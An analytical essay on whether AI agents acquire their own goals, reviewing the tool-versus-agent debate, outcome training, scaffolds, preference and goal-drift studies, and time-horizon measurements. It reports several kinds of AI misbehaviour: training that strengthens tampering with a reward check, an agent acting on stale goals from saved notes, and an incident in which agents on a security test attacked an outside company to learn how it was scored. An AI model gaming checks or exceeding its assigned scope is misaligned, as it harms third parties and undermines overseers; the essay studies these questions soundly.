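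The essayist Gwern Branwen replied in 2016 that AI systems built as tools would become agents. A person who has to approve every step is slow and expensive, so a company that lets its system act will outcompete one that doesn't. He added that agents would also be more intelligent, because they can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and which experiments to try. If he is right, the safer design is also less capable, and competition would select against it both for that and for its reliance on human approval.

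Eric Drexler took the other side in 2019, arguing that very capable AI could take the form of many separate services, each with a limited task. He argued that even AI research could be automated this way, without a single agent pursuing broad goals of its own. Customers mostly want a translation, a chip design or a diagnosis, and a service that delivers it and stops is easier to sell and check. His argument allows for agents with narrow assignments, so it disputes the need for broad, lasting goals more than the need for agency.

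Developments since then support Branwen's prediction about what companies would build. The 2025 proposal itself starts from the observation that leading companies are focusing on agents that can plan and act across almost every kind of task. Genewein and colleagues mention another incentive to build systems that act. If high-quality data run short, developers may be able to train on data their systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world.

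None of this shows that a predictor without goals is impossible, and one may suit the current market as a guardrail that checks agents. A company that sells agents could buy the guardrail just as it buys other security software. Each check would take time and computation, and false alarms would annoy customers, but the company could keep selling its agents.

Commercial use, however, would make it harder to meet the condition that keeps the predictor disinterested. Bengio and colleagues forbid developers to let the results of deployment influence which predictors they train and keep, but businesses normally use such results to decide what to keep. If a business offers two versions and keeps the one that more customers renew, it is selecting for an effect on customers, even if the training code contains no reward. After enough rounds, the remaining predictor could reassure people slightly more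 than the evidence warrants.

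## Where goal-directed behaviour in current systems comes from

The developers of today's leading models do this kind of selection themselves, by training models to achieve results. They then run the models in software that lets them act on a computer. Suppose one such model will eventually manage the servers of a small online shop, with instructions to keep the monthly bill below €500. Before it can do so, it goes through several stages, during which the source of its goal changes.

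### From prediction to a loop

A language model first learns to predict text, some of it written by managers who want to cut costs. It can convincingly continue a manager's email arguing for a cheaper server, but it can continue a sales pitch for expensive servers just as well. At this stage, any goal belongs to the writer of the text or the people in it. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) assumes, without testing it, that language models are not optimizers before reinforcement learning and that developers have to train them to act as optimizers. An optimizer in this sense steers towards one result from many starting points.

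Instruction training adds examples of requests with good answers, and people's ratings of the model's own answers. When a shop owner asks how to lower her bill, the model now gives her advice instead of adding more questions like hers, as it might have before. She supplies the goal, within limits set by the developer. The raters indirectly supply another goal, because training favours the kinds of answers they tend to like.

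Next comes reinforcement learning on outcomes. The model attempts tasks whose results software can check, such as making a program run faster without breaking it. The developer supplies the goal by writing the check. To see how this can produce persistence, suppose that the model tests its own work in a fraction p of its attempts. It succeeds 80% of the time when it tests and 50% of the time when it doesn't. Its average reward J, and the adjustment that training makes to the internal score θ behind p, are

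$$J = 0.5 + 0.3\,p, \qquad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \cdot 0.3\,p\,(1-p)$$

If p starts at 50% and the step size η is 4, one adjustment raises θ from 0 to 0.3 and p to about 57%. Further adjustments push p towards 100%, although nobody told the model to test anything. Training can strengthen unwanted behaviour in the same way, such as tampering with the check if that would earn full reward.

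The trained model still does nothing until someone runs it. A scaffold runs it repeatedly:

1. Put the goal, any saved notes and the first observation o₀ into the context window.
2. Run the model, which outputs an action a, either a command for a tool or a final answer.
3. If a is a final answer, or the run has reached its step limit, go to step 6.
4. Carry out the command and collect the resulting observation o, such as an error message.
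5. Add a and o to the context window and return to step 2.
6. Save notes for the next session and stop.

Upreti and colleagues write such a run as a trajectory:

$$\tau = (o_0, a_1, o_1, \dots, a_k, o_k)$$

For the shop, o₀ might be a bill of €620, a₁ a command that lists the servers, and o₁ a list that includes a machine nobody uses. The owner supplies the goal of €500 in step 1. The model supplies the smaller goals in step 2, such as finding out whether anything depends on the idle machine. The programmer who writes the scaffold decides which commands the model can use and how long it can continue.

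A model that saves notes between sessions can resume an unfinished plan a week later, so part of its goal comes from an earlier session rather than from the owner's current instructions. This can go wrong if the notes leave something out. For example, if the owner wanted to save money only until Christmas but the note contains only "keep the bill below €500", the system might still be cutting costs in January, after she has dropped that goal.

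Whether that makes the goal the system's own depends on how "agent" is defined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel quote two definitions. In Michael Wooldridge's, from 1999, agents act autonomously to meet "their design objectives", while in Stan Franklin and Art Graesser's, from 1997, an agent pursues "its own agenda". The shop's system clearly meets Wooldridge's definition, but it meets Franklin and Graesser's only if a leftover instruction can count as an agenda.

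### Whether models use their full ability

A system fully committed to an assigned goal would use every relevant ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested whether eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do this. Their score compares a model's average result R with the result that its own abilities should allow:

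$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{R_{\text{actual}} - R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{able}} - R_{\text{random}}}$$

An unskilled model can get the full score of 1 by using all the ability it has, but MacDermott and colleagues' measure would score it lower than a skilled model.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of up to five simulated blocks. It can measure each block any number of times, but the readings have a typical error of 10%. Averaging four readings halves that error. In a separate test, the researchers asked each model only to estimate the height of a single block. They used its errors to simulate the towers it would build if it measured just as carefully in the larger task. Suppose random pairs of blocks average 15 cm, the simulated towers 17.2 cm and the model's actual towers 16.5 cm. The score is the model's actual gain over random pairs divided by its simulated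 gain, which is 1.5 ÷ 2.2, or 0.68.

Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only part of the job. In a related task, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using their full ability, and the results don't rule out that they used all of it.

More skilled models were not always more goal-directed. OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a tower arrangement the researchers specified. When they also had to work out the best arrangement, they did no better than the other models. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they were still well short of what it was capable of building.

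The models' ranking stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable trait, at least in tasks with blocks. But a low score may not mean that a model lacks goals. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to give short answers and finish promptly, which would discourage repeated measurement. The models may have put brevity and speed ahead of building the tower.

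The tests date from early 2025 and exclude models that reason at length before acting, because those models often made up the environment's replies. Outcome training is central to such models, so the results provide little evidence about its effect.

### Consistent preferences

Everitt and colleagues studied only goals that they had assigned. If a model has aims of its own, it should prefer some outcomes to others even when nobody has given it a task. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such preferences in 23 models. They asked each model to choose between pairs from a list of 500 outcomes, which included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. From the answers they estimated an average utility μ and a variance σ² for each outcome:

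$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the model prefers x to y, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the average utility is 1 for the parrot and 0 for another outcome, and both variances are 0.5, the fraction is 1 and the model should choose the parrot 84% of the time.

A model that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has no consistent ranking. Random choices would produce such a cycle in a quarter of all groups of three options. Mazeika and colleagues found that cycles became less frequent as models grew, falling below 1% in the largest. They also asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, and the largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. They conclude that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful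 sense".

However, the models' choices had no consequences for them. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) made 20 models begin the tasks they had chosen. When the models chose between questions to answer, the more capable ones again tended to have fewer cycles (correlation −0.67). But some weaker models tended to pick the first option, and others the second. Because the researchers randomised the order, this habit creates cycles even if a model has no preference about the content.

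Without the six most biased models, the correlation was −0.60, and the rank correlation was no longer statistically significant. For a set of professional tasks, the same filter left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the unfiltered results because choosing by position is incoherent too. That is reasonable for describing behaviour. But the trend is weaker than it looks as evidence that capable models acquire values, because part of it may come from models learning to compare both options.

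Wang and colleagues also found preferences that don't obviously serve the developers' purposes. The models chose the shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. In another experiment, the researchers gave the models "free time" with a web browser and other tools. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models made more tool calls. The free-time experiment comes closer than the others to showing a model originate a goal, but the researchers still invited the models to act, ran them in a loop, and ended each session after at most ten turns.

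Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, raise a more serious objection: a model may rank outcomes consistently without being motivated by them. They first reproduced the consistent rankings in seven models, and their estimated utilities predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told the model in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. A panel of other models compared pairs of entries without seeing the prompts.

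| Prompt for one entry | Prompt for the other | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor funds an outcome the model ranks high | Sponsor funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Sponsor funds something harmful | No sponsor | 40.5% |

The models could evidently write better when the prompt urged them to, but promising an outcome they ranked high made no reliable difference. This can't be explained just by the models taking the sponsor to be fictional, because the harmful sponsor was equally fictional and did affect the work. Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. A trained aversion therefore seems to have influenced the models' behaviour, while a preference inferred from their choices did not.

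Models' rankings may also become inconsistent when the answers are amounts. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, studied models' estimates of what a person would pay for various items. If one item is worth €50 to someone and another €30, that person should be willing to pay €20 to swap the second for the first. The results suggest that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging other people's preferences, so the results bear only indirectly on Mazeika and colleagues' claim.

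### Whether errors serve a goal

If a capable model were pursuing a goal that its developers did not intend, its mistakes should tend in one direction. Hägele and colleagues tested this by asking models the same question many times and dividing the error into a systematic part and a random part:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}, \qquad \text{incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

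Suppose the right answer is 10 and a model answers 6, 8 and 10. The average is 8, so the squared bias is 4. The variance is 8 ÷ 3, or 2.67, and the total error is 6.67. The incoherence is the variance divided by the total error, or 0.4. A model that answered 8 every time would have an incoherence of 0, as if it were aiming at the wrong number.

Hägele and colleagues collected at least 30 answers per question from Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The random share of the models' errors grew as they reasoned longer or took more actions. Longer attempts at the same question were also more random than shorter ones, though about equally accurate, so the fact that hard questions take longer does not fully explain the pattern.

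Larger models in the Qwen3 family made fewer errors overall. Compared with smaller models' errors, their remaining errors were more systematic on easy questions but at least as random on the hardest ones. The trend on the hardest questions was noisy, and the largest model tested had only 32 billion parameters.

Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to resemble industrial accidents more often than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. They may be right, but this wouldn't show that such systems lack goals. A model that repairs 95 of 100 faulty programs is very effective at its assigned goal, yet its incoherence would be high if its five failures were random. The tasks they tested also had clear right answers, and they acknowledge that systematic errors could dominate if training rewards the wrong thing. Rewarding the wrong thing is also the most likely way for outcome training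 to produce an unintended goal.

### Goal drift over long tasks

A system can also lose its goal during a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, in charge of a simulated investment fund. The standing instructions gave each model a goal, such as minimising the emissions of the companies in the fund. The models then received news stories and emails that pushed them towards a competing goal, such as profit, but never told them to switch.

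The researchers measured drift as the fall in the share of available money that the model invested in line with its assigned goal. If the share was 90% in an undisturbed run and 40% under pressure, the drift was 0.5. When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to pursue profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Drift fell significantly in every model when the instructions added that this was its "one and only goal". The best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree.

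In another experiment, the models had instructions to make profits first, as a means of reducing emissions later. The longer the profit phase lasted, the more the models drifted from the emissions goal afterwards. Arike and colleagues see this as a possible early sign of "intrinsification", in which a means becomes a permanent goal.

Their own ablations support a less dramatic explanation. Drift occurred alongside a growing tendency to continue whatever pattern filled the context window. After many purchases of oil shares, another purchase is a likely continuation, and the model first learned to predict likely continuations. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), which draws on the same code, also concludes that pressure from the context can undermine an agent's goals.

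The profit-phase experiment comes close to an ablation of memory, because the weights stayed the same and the main change was how much history the model carried into the next phase. More history weakened the assigned goal, so memory doesn't simply make a system more persistent. But the researchers varied the amount of history only within one run, and didn't vary whether notes survive from one session to the next. GPT-6 Astra's weights also stayed fixed in its ARC-AGI-3 runs while the form of memory changed, but those runs were scored on success at assigned games, not on whether a goal lasted.

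Even less evidence isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. Everitt, Hägele and their colleagues did not compare the same model before and after outcome training. Wang and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that they had no comparison with models trained only on prediction. They report that aversion to tedium rose steeply with capability among nine models that always reason before answering (a correlation of 0.83), and less clearly among nine that don't (0.58, not statistically significant). This is at best weak evidence for an effect of reinforcement learning, because the groups are small and also differ in capability.

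A proper test would give outcome training to only some copies of one pretrained model. Researchers would run all the copies in the same loop, with and without lasting notes, then withdraw the goal and see which copies kept pursuing it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes of internal representations, and researchers could use similar probes to check whether outcome training changes how a network represents its goal.

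### What time horizons measure

Since these experiments, models have become able to complete much longer tasks. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. It first records how long skilled people take over each task, most of which involve software. It then runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

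$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{k}}$$

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model succeeds 50% of the time. With a horizon of 214 minutes and k equal to 1, it would succeed on about 67% of 107-minute tasks and about 33% of 428-minute tasks.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives GPT-5, released in August 2025, a time horizon of 214 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%, so GPT-5's horizon may be closer to three hours. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, but it calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

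The hours refer to human working time, and the model may finish much sooner. A 50% success rate is also too low for many jobs, such as managing a shop's servers.

To complete a task that takes a person two working days, a system has to keep track of its goal, notice failures and try other approaches. A long time horizon is therefore good evidence of goal-directed behaviour towards an assigned goal. It isn't evidence that the system originates goals, because METR supplies every task and decides what counts as success, so a model could have a one-month horizon and still do nothing until someone gave it a task.

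### Capability, training and deployment

More capable models have more consistent preferences, use tools more in their free time and complete longer tasks, but this trend doesn't show that agency follows from capability. The comparisons are between released products, and developers have usually also given the more capable models more outcome training, so the trend can't separate the effect of capability from that of outcome training. Capability alone also doesn't explain why GPT-4o built specified towers almost perfectly but did no better than weaker models when it had to plan them too, or why a model that can manage servers does nothing until a scaffold runs it.

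Training on outcomes has a clearer mechanism. Success on hard tasks often depends on checking, retrying and finding intermediate steps, so training rewards those habits. Bengio and colleagues start from a similar premise when they propose a predictor that never learns from the consequences of its answers. The July 2026 incident fits this explanation. METR reported that August that OpenAI agents working on an assigned security test had attacked an outside company, apparently mainly to find out how the test was scored. The incident shows that an assigned task can lead to subgoals nobody requested, but it doesn't prove that outcome training was responsible. The agents were also highly capable and had tools, and nobody ran the same test with copies that lacked the training.

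Deployment choices explain other parts of the behaviour. The people who deploy a model decide whether it runs in a loop, which tools it has, when it must stop and what it remembers. Arike and colleagues changed how firmly a model kept to its goal by adding a few sentences to its instructions. But a loop achieves little without a capable model, and the loop doesn't explain which subgoals the model chooses when nobody has specified them.

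The most plausible account is that deployment largely determines whether a model acts at all, while capability limits what it can achieve. Outcome training is the best candidate for explaining why it keeps trying and looks for steps that nobody suggested, though nobody has yet run the experiment that would confirm this. Changing the deployment may therefore not be enough to limit agency. The shop's owner can stop the system by switching off its loop, but any habits that training has built into the weights will remain and could reappear when another customer runs the same model with different tools.
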